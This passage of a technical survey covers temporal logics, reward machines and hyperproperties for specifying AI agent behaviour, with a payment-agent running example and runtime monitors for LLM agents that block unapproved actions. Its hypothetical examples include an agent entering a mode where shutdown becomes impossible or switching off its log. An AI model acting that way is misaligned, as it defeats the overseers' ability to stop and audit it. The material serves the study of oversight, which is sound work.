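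Logics that quantify over arbitrary relations are undecidable in general, but the release rule needs much less expressive power. *Temporal Logics with Language Parameters* (2019) studies extensions of LTL whose operators refer to formal languages, including those of pushdown automata, which use a stack as memory. Satisfiability is undecidable with deterministic pushdown automata in general, but it remains decidable if an event's type alone determines whether the automaton adds to the stack or removes from it. The release rule meets this condition because each approval can add a token and each release can remove one.

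In practice, the company would keep a balance, with the software adding 1 at each approval and subtracting 1 at each release. The requirement is then G(balance ≥ 0). If the software refuses any release when the balance is 0, "balance ≥ 0" is an inductive invariant that one can check in a single step. If the company never allows more than 100 unused approvals, a finite automaton can do the counting.

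*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the same device in a monitor for agents built on large language models (LLMs). The monitor keeps its counters outside the automaton and passes it only the results of comparisons, so the automaton stays finite and propositional LTL is enough. In the paper's example, a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed $42. If an agent with approval proposes a $50 refund, the comparison fails and the monitor blocks the call. Rates pose a similar problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that Boolean temporal logic cannot express a limit on false positives over a rolling window unless someone encodes the arithmetic in finitely many states.

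### When one run is not enough to show what was possible

An agent's traces alone don't determine whether "from every state the agent can reach, a shutdown is still possible" is true, although it sounds like a condition on runs. Suppose that at each step an agent either keeps working or shuts down, and that it can keep working for ever. Suppose we then let it choose, at the start, to enter a mode in which it looks the same from outside but can never shut down. The requirement was true before this change and is now false, even though the change adds no new trace, because working for ever was already possible.

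Branching-time logics describe the tree of all possible futures instead. They add A ("on every path from here") and E ("on some path from here"), so the requirement can be written AG EF off. CTL\* allows any combination of these with the LTL operators. In a tree, a path is an infinite set of states, so A and E are second-order quantifiers restricted to sets that form paths. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, reports that CTL\* matches monadic path logic, in which set quantifiers range only over paths. Adding quantifiers over arbitrary sets of states to CTL\* gives it the power of MSO on trees. Michael Rabin proved in 1969 that MSO on infinite binary trees is also decidable.

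### Time and unbounded data together

A balance does not show *which* payment an overseer approved. First-order temporal logic lets temporal operators and quantifiers over data appear in the same formula, so that x can stand for any invoice:

G ∀x (Release(x) → O Approve(x))

G ∀x (Release(x) → X G ¬Release(x))

The agent releases an invoice only after someone has approved it, and never releases it twice. If each approval covers one invoice, the two formulas together guarantee that releases never exceed approvals. The invoice number replaces the matching relation M.

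*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) states its rules for agents in a logic of this kind that also has time limits, such as "consent within the last 24 hours". It defines five general rules, each requiring earlier approval, consent or confirmation for one class of risky action: destroying data, removing a protection, committing money, sending information out, and operating or reconfiguring a device.

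Satisfiability of LTL is decidable, and first-order validity is semi-decidable, but validity in the combined logic is not even semi-decidable, because a formula can describe the computation of a Turing machine. The objects are the cells of the machine's tape, and each moment is one step of the computation. Predicates record the symbol in each cell and the position of the head, and a fixed relation links neighbouring cells. The machine's rules concern only a few neighbouring cells at one moment and the next, so formulas that begin with G ∀x can express them. Adding "F halt" gives a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can determine in every case.

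Satisfiability becomes a harder problem when the machine can choose between moves. If we add "G F start", the formula is satisfiable exactly when some endless sequence of choices brings the machine back to its starting state infinitely often. "There exists an endless sequence of choices" is a second-order quantifier over the natural numbers, and testing satisfiability here is as hard as any problem that can be stated with one such quantifier followed by a first-order formula of arithmetic. The second-order power comes from G and F, which range over exactly the moments 0, 1, 2 and so on. First-order axioms can't exclude extra numbers, as the endless countdowns showed.

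None of this prevents checking a run that has already happened. *VIGIL* (2026) explains that a safety property unfolds into a formula without quantifiers once the recorded trace is finite. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check each action before the agent takes it. The tool translates the policy and the trace so far, including the proposed action, into first-order logic, and a solver determines whether the action complies. In one example, an agent may open a customer's order only after it has found the customer's ID from an email address, and only if the order belongs to that ID. Instead of temporal operators, *Sapien* (2026) uses regular expressions that can store and compare data values.

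### What specifications for AI agents contain

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of LLM agents. It finds that 13 are based on temporal logic, more than on any other formalism. It defines a safety property as a formula of LTL or one of two branching-time logics, read over finite traces. Under that definition, "the log is checked at every even step" is not a safety property unless someone adds the clock bit.

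The most detailed list of requirements is in Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*. It contains 30 temporal properties, 16 for a host agent that divides a user's request into sub-tasks and 14 for the life of a single sub-task. By the paper's own labels, they divide as follows:

| Category | Number | Example |
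|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 12 | every request eventually gets a response |
| Safety | 10 | the host calls only tools and agents that have passed validation |
| Transition constraints | 3 | a failed sub-task with no fallback is retried, cancelled or ends in error |
| Fairness | 2 | every call to another agent eventually gets a response |
| Reachability | 2 | the host can reach a state in which it replies |
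| Completeness | 1 | every request leads to a clarification or a plan |

Twenty-eight of the 30 properties use only "on every path" and have direct equivalents in LTL, although five of these also quantify over sub-tasks or external tools and agents. For a fixed plan, one can write out those quantifiers case by case. Only the two reachability properties need branching time. Allegrini and colleagues describe the state in question as "always possible" to reach, but their formula has the form EF reply, which is true if at least one path from the start leads to a reply. The stronger requirement, that a reply can be reached from every reachable state, is AG EF reply.

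None of the 30 properties involves counting events, quantifying over sets or following a delegation chain of arbitrary length. Allegrini and colleagues warn, however, that an agent without access to a sensitive tool might reach it by delegating to an agent that has access. Banning this for any number of intermediaries is a reachability requirement, so expressing such a ban takes a set quantifier, a fixpoint or a stored relation.

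*VIGIL* similarly sorts the rules in agents' skill descriptions into three patterns: one action must precede another, one must follow another, or something must never happen. All three fit LTL once the vocabulary includes the relevant facts about data, but this doesn't settle whether norms in general fit it. Because agents' sessions end, a monitor can also enforce "eventually" in a limited way. In Xiao and colleagues' system, a duty to confirm each refund stays open during the session, and the agent gets a reminder at the end. If it still sends no confirmation, the monitor records a violation.

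## Reward machines and objectives for learning agents

Many agents learn from experience, and their designers have to turn each requirement into an objective for the agent to maximise. In reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. Usually the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that the total stays finite.

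Most reward functions are Markovian, meaning the reward depends only on the latest step. If the environment's state doesn't record past approvals and payments, such a function gives a proper payment and a duplicate the same reward, because the two steps look the same.

### A reward machine for one invoice

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 so that rewards could depend on history. A reward machine consists of:

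- a finite set U of states, with a start state u₀ and possibly some final states that end the run;
- a finite set P of events;
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next state for each state and each set of events;
- a reward function δᵣ, which gives a number for each move from one state to another.

A separate labelling function gives the set of events Lᵢ that occur at each step i. In *RM-VLM*'s (2026) version of the definition, the machine moves from state uᵢ to uᵢ₊₁ = δᵤ(uᵢ, Lᵢ) and issues the reward δᵣ(uᵢ, uᵢ₊₁).

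Suppose the payment agent should get approval for an invoice, then pay it, and never pay it twice. With at most one event per step, four states are enough:

| State | On "approve" | On "pay" | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (start) | go to approved, 0 | go to violation, −10 | stay, 0 |
| approved | stay, 0 | go to paid, +1 | stay, 0 |
| paid | stay, 0 | go to violation, −10 | stay, 0 |
| violation (final) | – | – | – |

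Here is what the machine does on two runs:

| Step | Careful run | Reward | Careless run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve: waiting → approved | 0 | approve: waiting → approved | 0 |
| 1 | nothing | 0 | pay: approved → paid | 1 |
| 2 | pay: approved → paid | 1 | nothing | 0 |
| 3 | nothing | 0 | pay: paid → violation | −10 |

With γ = 0.9, the careful run earns 0.9² = 0.81 and the careless run earns 0.9 − 10 × 0.9³ = −6.39. Many definitions of reward machines, such as the one in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), include an accepting state that marks a completed task and usually ends the run. "Paid" should not be the accepting state here, because the run would end before any second payment.

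The policy needs the machine's state as an input, as well as the environment's. The reward is Markovian again over pairs of these states, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. The machine's state is one more stored witness, like the clock bit for even steps. The machine can also speed up learning. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) describes a method that uses each real step to compute what would have happened in the machine's other states. For example, after one approved payment, the agent also learns that the same payment would have lost it 10 points in "waiting" or "paid".

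The reward machine detects every violation, but the reward only subtracts a penalty for each one. Suppose the agent gets 1 for each invoice paid and loses 10 for each duplicate payment, and the only available way of paying duplicates 5% of payments. Ignoring discounting, paying earns 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per invoice on average, which is better than never paying. A larger penalty lowers the duplication rate at which paying is still worthwhile, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

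### Its place among the logics

For any reward that a reward machine gives, a finite automaton can recognise the set of finite histories that earn it at their latest step. By the finite-trace version of Büchi's theorem, a monadic second-order (MSO) formula defines that set. Conversely, *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward machine can encode any behaviour that a finite automaton can recognise. A reward machine can therefore penalise each missed log check at an even step, which LTL cannot express. In this respect, reward machines already have the expressive power of MSO.

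A reward machine reads a single run, so its rewards cannot depend on what happens in other runs. It also assigns rewards only after each finite stretch of the run, and the discounted sum combines them. It has no equivalent of a Büchi automaton's condition that an accepting state must occur infinitely often.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formalisms, including reward machines and LTL. For them, an environment consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states, and an objective is a ranking of policies, with ties allowed. Formalism X is at least as expressive as formalism Y if

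for every environment E, Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E),

where Ord_X(E) is the set of rankings that X can produce in E. They chose rankings over best policies because training often fails to find the best policy, and a ranking still provides guidance then.

"On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning" compares 17 formalisms and determines, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express every objective the second can. Reward machines can express every objective that Markovian rewards can, and more. Reward machines, linear temporal logic (LTL) and limit-average rewards, which rank policies by their long-run average reward per step, can each express objectives that the other two cannot. A formalism that assigns an arbitrary number to each whole run and takes the expected value is more expressive than all three. It still cannot express every objective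 that outer nonlinear rewards can, which apply a function to the expected total reward.

These tasks separate them:

| Task | Can express it | Cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter a certain state, with every non-zero chance per step equally bad | LTL, limit-average rewards | reward machines, Markovian rewards |
| Rank three actions, each repeated for ever, as best, middling and worst | Markovian and limit-average rewards, reward machines | LTL |
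| Prefer one of two routes to the same permanent end state | Markovian rewards, reward machines, LTL | limit-average rewards |
| Take different actions in two states, no matter which goes where | reward machines, LTL, outer nonlinear rewards | Markovian rewards |
| Take each of three actions sooner or later | LTL | outer nonlinear rewards |
| Give a certain run at least a 50% chance, with no credit for more | outer nonlinear rewards | LTL, limit-average rewards, reward machines |

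When nothing is random, a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) cannot rank three actions from best to worst, because each run either satisfies the formula or violates it, so there are only two grades.

The comparison covers only memoryless policies, which choose actions from the environment's current state alone. The payment agent needs memory unless that state includes the reward machine's state. Subramani and colleagues note that every result of the form "X cannot express what Y can" also holds for policies with memory, but some of the positive results do not.

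### Why reward machines cannot express "never, at any probability"

Suppose that at each step the agent can keep its log running or switch it off for good. Let π_α be the policy that switches the log off with probability α at each step while it is running. The company prefers π₀ to all the other policies and ranks the others equally.

The LTL formula G log produces this ranking. It has probability 1 under π₀. Under any other policy, the agent eventually switches the log off with probability 1, so the formula has probability 0. A limit-average objective with a reward of 1 for each step the log is running gives the same values.

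Subramani and colleagues prove that no reward machine produces it. Slightly simplified, the proof runs as follows.

1. A reward machine has finitely many states and the environment has finitely many transitions, so all rewards are between −c and c for some number c.
2. Under π_α, the log is still running after step t with probability (1 − α)ᵗ⁺¹. In that case the history so far is the same as under π₀, and so is the reward at step t.
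3. The expected rewards at step t under the two policies therefore differ by at most 2c(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ⁺¹).
4. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up over all steps gives a total difference of at most 2cα/(1 − γ)².
5. As α approaches 0, so does this bound. But every π_α with α > 0 has the same value, so π₀ must have that value too. This contradicts the company's preference for π₀.

The proof uses only the discount and the bound on rewards, so even infinite memory would not help. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) belongs to a line of work that replaces the discounted sum with a long-run average.

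The LTL ranking may not be the right one for the company. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of switching off its log at each step keeps it running for a million steps on average. LTL gives this agent the same value as one that switches the log off immediately. For an agent that will run for a few thousand steps, the discounted ranking is closer to what most people would want.

### Risk limits and equal treatment

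Some safety objectives depend on how often an event occurs across runs. Suppose the company will accept any policy under which at most 1% of sessions contain a double payment. It has no preference among these policies but prefers them to all others.

Let f be any function that gives each run a number, and rank policies by the expected value of f. If clean sessions get a and sessions with a double payment get b, a policy with risk p has the value

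(1 − p)a + pb.

The company is indifferent between p = 0 and p = 0.01, so a = b. Every policy then has the same value, including one that always pays twice. Subramani and colleagues give this argument for a threshold of one half. Raising the order of the logic doesn't help, since f can be the truth value of any formula about a single run. Outer nonlinear rewards succeed because they apply the threshold after computing the risk.

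Equal treatment fails for a similar reason. Suppose each session has one invoice, from supplier A or supplier B with equal probability, and the agent pays on time or late. The company wants the agent to treat the suppliers alike, so it prefers "both on time" and "both late" to either policy that favours one supplier. Under any f, the values of the two equal policies add up to

½[f(A on time) + f(B on time) + f(A late) + f(B late)],

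and so do the values of the two unequal ones. The equal policies therefore can't both be better than both unequal ones. An outer nonlinear reward can give +1 when A's invoice is on time and −1 when B's is, take the expected value, and penalise its distance from zero.

The company could instead treat the agent's entire deployment as one run and count the late payments to each supplier. A function of that single run can compare the counts. This changes the requirement from equal probabilities to equal observed frequencies, which auditors may prefer, but the company can't check it until there are enough payments to compare.

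Using a threshold such as the 1% limit as the complete ranking of policies can fairly be criticized as irrational. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfying a few axioms can always be expressed as an expected value. The 1% limit violates their independence axiom, because the company prefers a clean session to a double payment but doesn't mind a 1% chance of getting the double payment instead. In practice, a company can treat the limit as a constraint and use an ordinary reward to rank the policies that meet it. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives guarantees on the amount of data needed for one class of constrained problems, but leaves multiple constraints to future work.

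Strict priorities are even harder to express. Suppose the company always prefers the policy with the lower risk of double payment, and uses speed only to break ties. Subramani and colleagues prove that no assignment of real numbers to policies gives this ranking. If one did, the numbers for the slowest and fastest policies at each level of risk would mark the ends of an interval, and intervals for different levels could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels of risk and only countably many rational numbers. The ranking requires separate scores for risk and speed, with risk compared first.

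### Stacks, counters and quantifiers

An ordinary reward machine cannot enforce the rule that releases never exceed approvals, because its memory is finite. Varricchione and colleagues' pushdown reward machine adds a stack, which can hold one token for each unused approval, so the machine can penalise a release when no token is left. A stack also suits nested delegation, in which each sub-agent must report back before the agent that delegated to it does.

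Counting reward automata, which Tristan Bester and colleagues proposed in 2024, use counters instead of a stack. With one counter, they are less expressive than machines with a stack, but with two or more they can simulate any Turing machine.

Extra memory makes learning harder because the policy may need a different action for each possible content of the stack. If each step of a 20-step episode adds at most one symbol, chosen from two, the stack has about two million possible contents. If the policy's input includes only the top of the stack, there are three cases, one for each symbol and one for an empty stack. The release rule uses only one kind of token, so even the full stack has only 21 possible contents.

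In one experiment, Varricchione and colleagues had agents find a treasure in a maze and return by the same path. Agents that saw only the top of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells. Those that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest maze. Of the two agents with counters, one also learned it only in the smallest maze, and the other never learned it. The counters had to encode the whole path as a number, which grew exponentially with the path's length. The task is ideal for stacks, however, and the paper recommends choosing case by case.

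*FORM* (2025) extends reward machines with first-order logic, so a single transition can have a condition such as "every invoice in the batch has an approval", whatever the size of the batch. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses a different restriction. An ordinary reward machine gives a fixed reward for each transition, so it cannot represent noisy rewards.

### Learning an LTL objective from finite data

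An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a limited number of samples. The limit may depend on the desired accuracy and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it has a finite horizon, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true, as with "the agent pays within ten steps". The safety property "the agent never switches off its log" is not PAC-learnable, because a violation can come arbitrarily late.

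For example, suppose an agent must settle on one of two payment services after trying them N times in total. One is harmless, and the other destroys the log with probability p at each use. For any N, p could be as small as 1/(100N). The agent would then have at most a 1% chance of seeing a failure, so it could almost never tell from its data which service is harmless. If it chooses wrongly, the probability that the log survives for ever is 0 instead of 1.

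With a discounted reward, the same mistake would barely change the expected total, because p is so small. The jump in value that prevents reward machines from expressing the LTL ranking also makes the ranking unlearnable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows that computably continuous objectives, which have no such jumps, are PAC-learnable.

People still train agents on LTL formulas. Most methods translate the formula into an automaton and reward the agent for visiting accepting states. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, their best policies are guaranteed to be optimal for the formula only when certain parameters are taken to a limit that no actual training run can reach. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, criticises earlier methods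 for leaving it unclear how to set these parameters, and develops a provably optimal algorithm that needs fewer samples. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which allows success in the long run but rules out a bound on the number of samples that holds for every environment.

More knowledge about the environment can also help. If the company knows that p is at least 1 in 1,000 for the harmful service, 5,000 trials of each service will expose it with over 99% probability. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) relies on another quantity, the expected conditional distance, which measures how long successful runs take to reach their goal.

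### Rewards for requirements on several runs

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents on formulas of HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over traces to LTL. In its main example, a firefighter and a medic move around a grid. For every path τ₁ of the firefighter, there should be a path τ₂ of the medic such that they stay within two cells of each other, the medic enters no burning cell, and together they put out all the fires and rescue all the victims.

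The method first replaces "for every τ₁ there exists τ₂" with "there exists a function F such that, for every τ₁, F(τ₁) is a suitable τ₂". The new quantifier ranges over functions on traces, and the trained neural network serves as the witness. The network's task is harder than the formula requires, because the formula lets τ₂ depend on the whole of τ₁, while the medic must act at each step without knowing the firefighter's later moves.

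The method then turns the rest of the formula into a score. At each step, the distance condition scores 3 minus the current distance, and "always" takes the lowest score over all steps. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1, while distances of 1, 4 and 2 give −1. A standard learning algorithm then uses this score as the reward.

In another task, two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared an ordinary learning algorithm with two variants: one with a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions, and one with the HyperLTL reward. The averages on four maps were:

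| Map | Ordinary: steps, collisions | Shield: steps, collisions | HyperLTL reward: steps, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95, 0.19 | 17.4, 0 | 7.58, 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.46, 0.28 | 75.2, 0 | 11.90, 0.53 |
| SUNY | 11.99, 0.01 | 11.50, 0 | 12.48, 0 |
| MIT | 41.28, 0.2 | 33.46, 0 | 23.20, 0 |

The HyperLTL reward produced much shorter routes on three maps. On ISR and Pentagon it also produced slightly more collisions than ordinary learning, though the difference is within the margin of error. The formula forbids every collision, and Hsu and colleagues prove that an optimal network maximises the probability of satisfying it, but a thousand episodes of training did not produce such a network on these two maps. The shield prevented all collisions, but its routes were longer than those under the HyperLTL reward on three of the four maps. Shields of this kind can enforce only formulas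 that begin with "for all traces", so they cannot replace the reward when a property also requires some trace to exist.

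## Requirements that compare several runs

Suppose the company's agent also pays invoices for a client that wants to keep secret whether it is short of cash. Suppliers can't see the client's accounts, but they see when each payment arrives. The company requires that payments not reveal the client's secret.

No single run can violate this requirement, because whether a late payment reveals anything depends on whether the agent might also have paid late when the client had plenty of cash. Two small systems show that no condition on single traces can express the requirement. In both systems, each run contains one invoice, which the agent pays either early or late.

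- System A has four runs: the client has plenty or is short, and in either case the agent may pay early or late.
- System B has two runs: the agent pays early if the client has plenty and late if it is short.

In system A, the payment date is compatible with either secret, but in system B it reveals the secret. Suppose a trace property P captured the requirement. System A complies, so all four of its runs would be in P. The two runs of B are among those four, so B would also satisfy P, even though it violates the requirement.

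### Sets of sets of traces

Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. A system with the set of traces T has a trace property P if T ⊆ P, and it has a hyperproperty **H** if T ∈ **H**. A hyperproperty therefore specifies which systems are acceptable. Every trace property P corresponds to the hyperproperty consisting of all subsets of P.

Service agreements are one example. Suppose a company promises suppliers a mean response time of at most one day, taken over all runs. A run with a ten-day wait is acceptable if enough other runs are quick, so no run passes or fails on its own. If the company instead promised a mean of at most one day *within each run*, that would be a trace property.

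### Noninterference in HyperLTL

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, which requires that users with low clearance see the same outputs as they would if users with high clearance had entered nothing. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL to state such policies. A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers over the system's runs, followed by an LTL formula in which every fact is labelled with a run. For example, pay_π means that the agent pays in run π. Time advances in all the named runs together.

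One version of noninterference, called noninference, replaces the secret with a harmless dummy value. Here the dummy value is "not short of cash":

∀π ∃π′ G(¬short_π′ ∧ (invoice_π ↔ invoice_π′) ∧ (pay_π ↔ pay_π′))

For every run there is a run in which the client is never short of cash and suppliers see exactly the same events. Observational determinism takes a different approach:

∀π ∀π′ ((invoice_π ↔ invoice_π′) → G(pay_π ↔ pay_π′))

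The formula requires that if two runs start with the same invoice, their payments agree at every moment. The payments then depend only on the invoice, so the secret can't influence them, even though it doesn't appear in the formula.

Generalised noninterference requires that any secret be compatible with any public behaviour:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ G((short_π ↔ short_π″) ∧ (invoice_π′ ↔ invoice_π″) ∧ (pay_π′ ↔ pay_π″))

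The three formulas disagree about some very small systems, even if the invoice is always the same:

| System | Runs | Observational determinism | Noninference | Generalised noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | plenty/early, plenty/late, short/early, short/late | no | yes | yes |
| B | plenty/early, short/late | no | no | no |
| C | plenty/early, plenty/late, short/late | no | yes | no |
| D | plenty/early, short/early | yes | yes | yes |

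In system C, an early payment reveals that the client has plenty of cash. Noninference permits this because it protects the client only when the client is short of cash.

System A violates observational determinism even if the agent chooses the date by tossing a coin. It satisfies generalised noninterference, but that property depends only on which runs are possible, not on how likely they are. If the agent in A pays late 99% of the time when the client is short and 1% of the time otherwise, a supplier can guess the secret quite reliably. Clarkson and colleagues point out that the right policy depends on what the adversary can observe and influence. One of their example programs counts down from a secret number and outputs nothing. It satisfies observational determinism, but anyone who can time it learns something about the number. To rule out this leak, the vocabulary of public facts has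 to include "the program has finished".

Sometimes the company has to reveal part of a secret. Suppose the agent rejects some invoices for confidential reasons, and suppliers are allowed to know whether it rejected theirs. The company can add rejected_π ↔ rejected_π′, evaluated when the agent decides, to the "if" part of observational determinism. The requirement then applies only to pairs of runs with the same decision, so the agent is allowed to reveal the decision but nothing more about the secret.

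### Why refinement can break a requirement

Developers often start with a loose specification and narrow it down. The specification might allow payment at any time within 30 days, and a programmer might later decide that the agent should pay late whenever the client is short of cash, to avoid overdraft fees. Every run still meets the specification, but this decision turns system A into system B, which leaks the secret.

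Narrowing a system in this way, called refinement, removes runs and adds none. It cannot break a trace property, because if all the old runs were in P, the remaining ones are too. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement is safe for a hyperproperty exactly when every subset of an acceptable system is also acceptable. Observational determinism meets this condition, since removing runs cannot create a pair that disagrees. Generalised noninterference doesn't, because the removed run may be the only one that satisfied the "there exists" condition. If the company checks generalised noninterference on a design, it has to repeat the check on the finished software.

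### Checking several copies at once

Some hyperproperties reduce to ordinary safety. A hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation can be shown with at most k finite beginnings of runs, and no continuation or additional run can repair it. Observational determinism is 2-safety because two runs with the same invoice and different payments are enough to show a violation.

To check a 2-safety requirement, one can run two copies of the system side by side, a technique called self-composition. Each state of the combined system is a pair of states, and each of its traces is a pair of traces. Observational determinism becomes an LTL formula about one trace of the combined system:

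(invoice₁ ↔ invoice₂) → G(pay₁ ↔ pay₂)

Clarkson and Schneider prove that this works for every k. For each k-safety hyperproperty, there is a safety property that k copies of a system have exactly when the system has the hyperproperty. We can therefore prove the hyperproperty with an inductive invariant over the k copies. If the agent sets its payment dates from the invoice alone, a suitable invariant for two copies with the same invoice is "both copies have the same list of payment dates". If the dates also depend on the client's balance, this invariant fails at the step where the agent consults the balance.

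Each additional copy multiplies the number of states. Suppose the company splits the key to its account into five shares, and the agent must never output all five, even over several runs. A violation can take five runs to expose, so the check needs five copies, which turn a system with 1,000 states into one with up to 10¹⁵. Clarkson and Schneider also consider requiring that a system never output all the shares of a secret, however many there are. Any violation still appears within a finite number of runs, but no fixed number of copies is enough to check the requirement.

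The company can also look for violations in its logs. To monitor observational determinism, it compares each new session with all the earlier ones, or about 50 million pairs after 10,000 sessions. Finkbeiner describes tools that reduce this work by storing shared beginnings only once and skipping redundant pairs. But no finite log can refute generalised noninterference, because the missing run might still occur later.

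### Model checking and the cost of alternation

A model checker can check a formula that mixes "for all" with "there exists", such as ∀π ∃π′ ψ, but copying the system is not enough.

1. It translates ψ into a Büchi automaton that reads two traces at once.
2. It combines this automaton with the system, so that π′ has to be one of the system's runs, and then deletes π′ from what the automaton reads. The result accepts exactly those traces π for which a suitable π′ exists.
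3. It builds the complement, an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that the automaton from step 2 rejects.
4. It checks that the complement accepts no run of the system.

Step 3 is expensive, as "not" was in the translation of MSO formulas. The complement has to keep track of all the ways in which the original automaton could read a trace, which can take 2ⁿ states or more if the original has n. Each further switch between "for all" and "there exists" requires another complement. For a fixed formula, Finkbeiner gives these costs:

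| Switches between quantifiers | Example | Memory needed as the system grows |
|---|---|---|
| none | observational determinism | logarithmic |
| one | noninference, generalised noninterference | polynomial |
| two | ∀π ∃π′ ∀π″ … | exponential |
| three | ∀π ∃π′ ∀π″ ∃π‴ … | doubly exponential |

Polynomial memory is enough for one switch because the program can generate the states of the complement as needed. It is also enough for any fixed number of switches if the system has no loops apart from idling at the end, as when sessions have limited length.

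People can also avoid the complement by supplying a witness for "there exists": a strategy that picks the next step of π′ from what has happened in π so far. According to *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025), MCHyper, an early model checker, needs its user to supply such a witness. Because the strategy can't depend on later steps of π, a working one may not exist even when the formula is true.

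In 2014, Clarkson and colleagues called their first algorithm impractical for real-world programs. In *OmegaHyper*, Pacheco (2026) tested a new tool on 120 published problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each on a laptop. It solved 22 problems that neither of two earlier tools of the same type could, and failed on only one that either of them had solved.

In one of these problems, a program compares a secret three-bit PIN with a number that counts down to zero. A match changes the order in which two parts of the program run, which affects the public result. The requirement is that for every run in which each part keeps getting its turn, some run with a different PIN ends with the same result. The tool found a leak for the PIN 001 when the number could start anywhere, and proved the requirement when the number had to start below the PIN, so that the two never matched. It kept the PIN and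 the choice of which part runs next out of the stored states, which reduced their number from 9,342 to 731 in the leaking version. Only two of the 120 problems have more than one switch between quantifiers, so the results show little about the higher rows of the table.

Finding out whether a HyperLTL formula is satisfiable is harder still. A satisfiable LTL formula is always true of some trace that ends in a repeating loop, but *The First-Order Logic of Hyperproperties* gives a HyperLTL formula that only infinite sets of traces satisfy. Adapted to the payment agent, the formula requires every run to contain exactly one payment, some run to pay at moment 0, and every run to have another run that pays one moment later. Policies that use only "for all" are easier to compare. Finkbeiner notes that an algorithm can determine whether one such policy implies another.

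### One moment in every run

By Kamp's theorem, LTL is as expressive as first-order logic on a single trace. HyperLTL, however, is weaker than first-order logic on sets of traces.

Suppose the company wants a maintenance slot, a fixed moment at which the agent is not paying anyone in any run. Let the objects be positions on traces, and let E(x, y) mean that x and y are at the same time, possibly on different traces. The requirement is

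∃x ∀y (E(x, y) → ¬Pay(y))

The HyperLTL formula ∀π F ¬pay_π is too weak, since each run may be idle at a different moment. Comparing runs in pairs doesn't help either:

∀π ∀π′ F(¬pay_π ∧ ¬pay_π′)

Suppose one run is idle only at moments 1 and 2, another only at 2 and 3, and a third only at 1 and 3. Each pair shares an idle moment, but there is no moment when all three are idle. Similarly, comparing four runs three at a time cannot establish that all four share an idle moment. *The First-Order Logic of Hyperproperties* relies on a proof by Laura Bozzelli and colleagues that no HyperLTL formula expresses such a requirement. A HyperLTL formula first picks a fixed number of runs and then compares them over time, whereas the maintenance slot must be a single moment when every run is idle. With only one run, the difference disappears. The paper also shows that first-order logic becomes exactly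 as expressive as HyperLTL if a formula must first choose its runs and may then refer only to positions on those runs.

Finkbeiner gives a common deadline for all runs as an example of what HyperLTL cannot express. But if the event is permanent, as a final shutdown is, there is a way around this:

∃π ∀π′ (F off_π ∧ G(off_π → off_π′))

If every run shuts down by some common deadline, the last run to shut down is the witness, because all the others have shut down by then. The maintenance slot, a time when the agent is idle in every run, has no such witness among the runs, because an idle agent can become busy again.

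The software can supply one instead, in the form of a signal *slot* that comes on at the same moments in every run:

∀π ∀π′ (F slot_π ∧ G(slot_π ↔ slot_π′) ∧ G(slot_π → ¬pay_π))

HyperQPTL, an extension of HyperLTL, can quantify over such signals even if the software doesn't provide them. It can express everything that first-order logic with E can, and its model checking problem is still decidable. Monadic second-order logic with E goes further and loses decidability, although on single traces it is no more expressive than LTL with quantifiers over signals. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics*, conclude that the equal-time relation seems to add more expressive power than variables for traces do. (Hyper²LTL, which quantifies over sets of traces, is a different extension.)

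### Robust and fair neural networks

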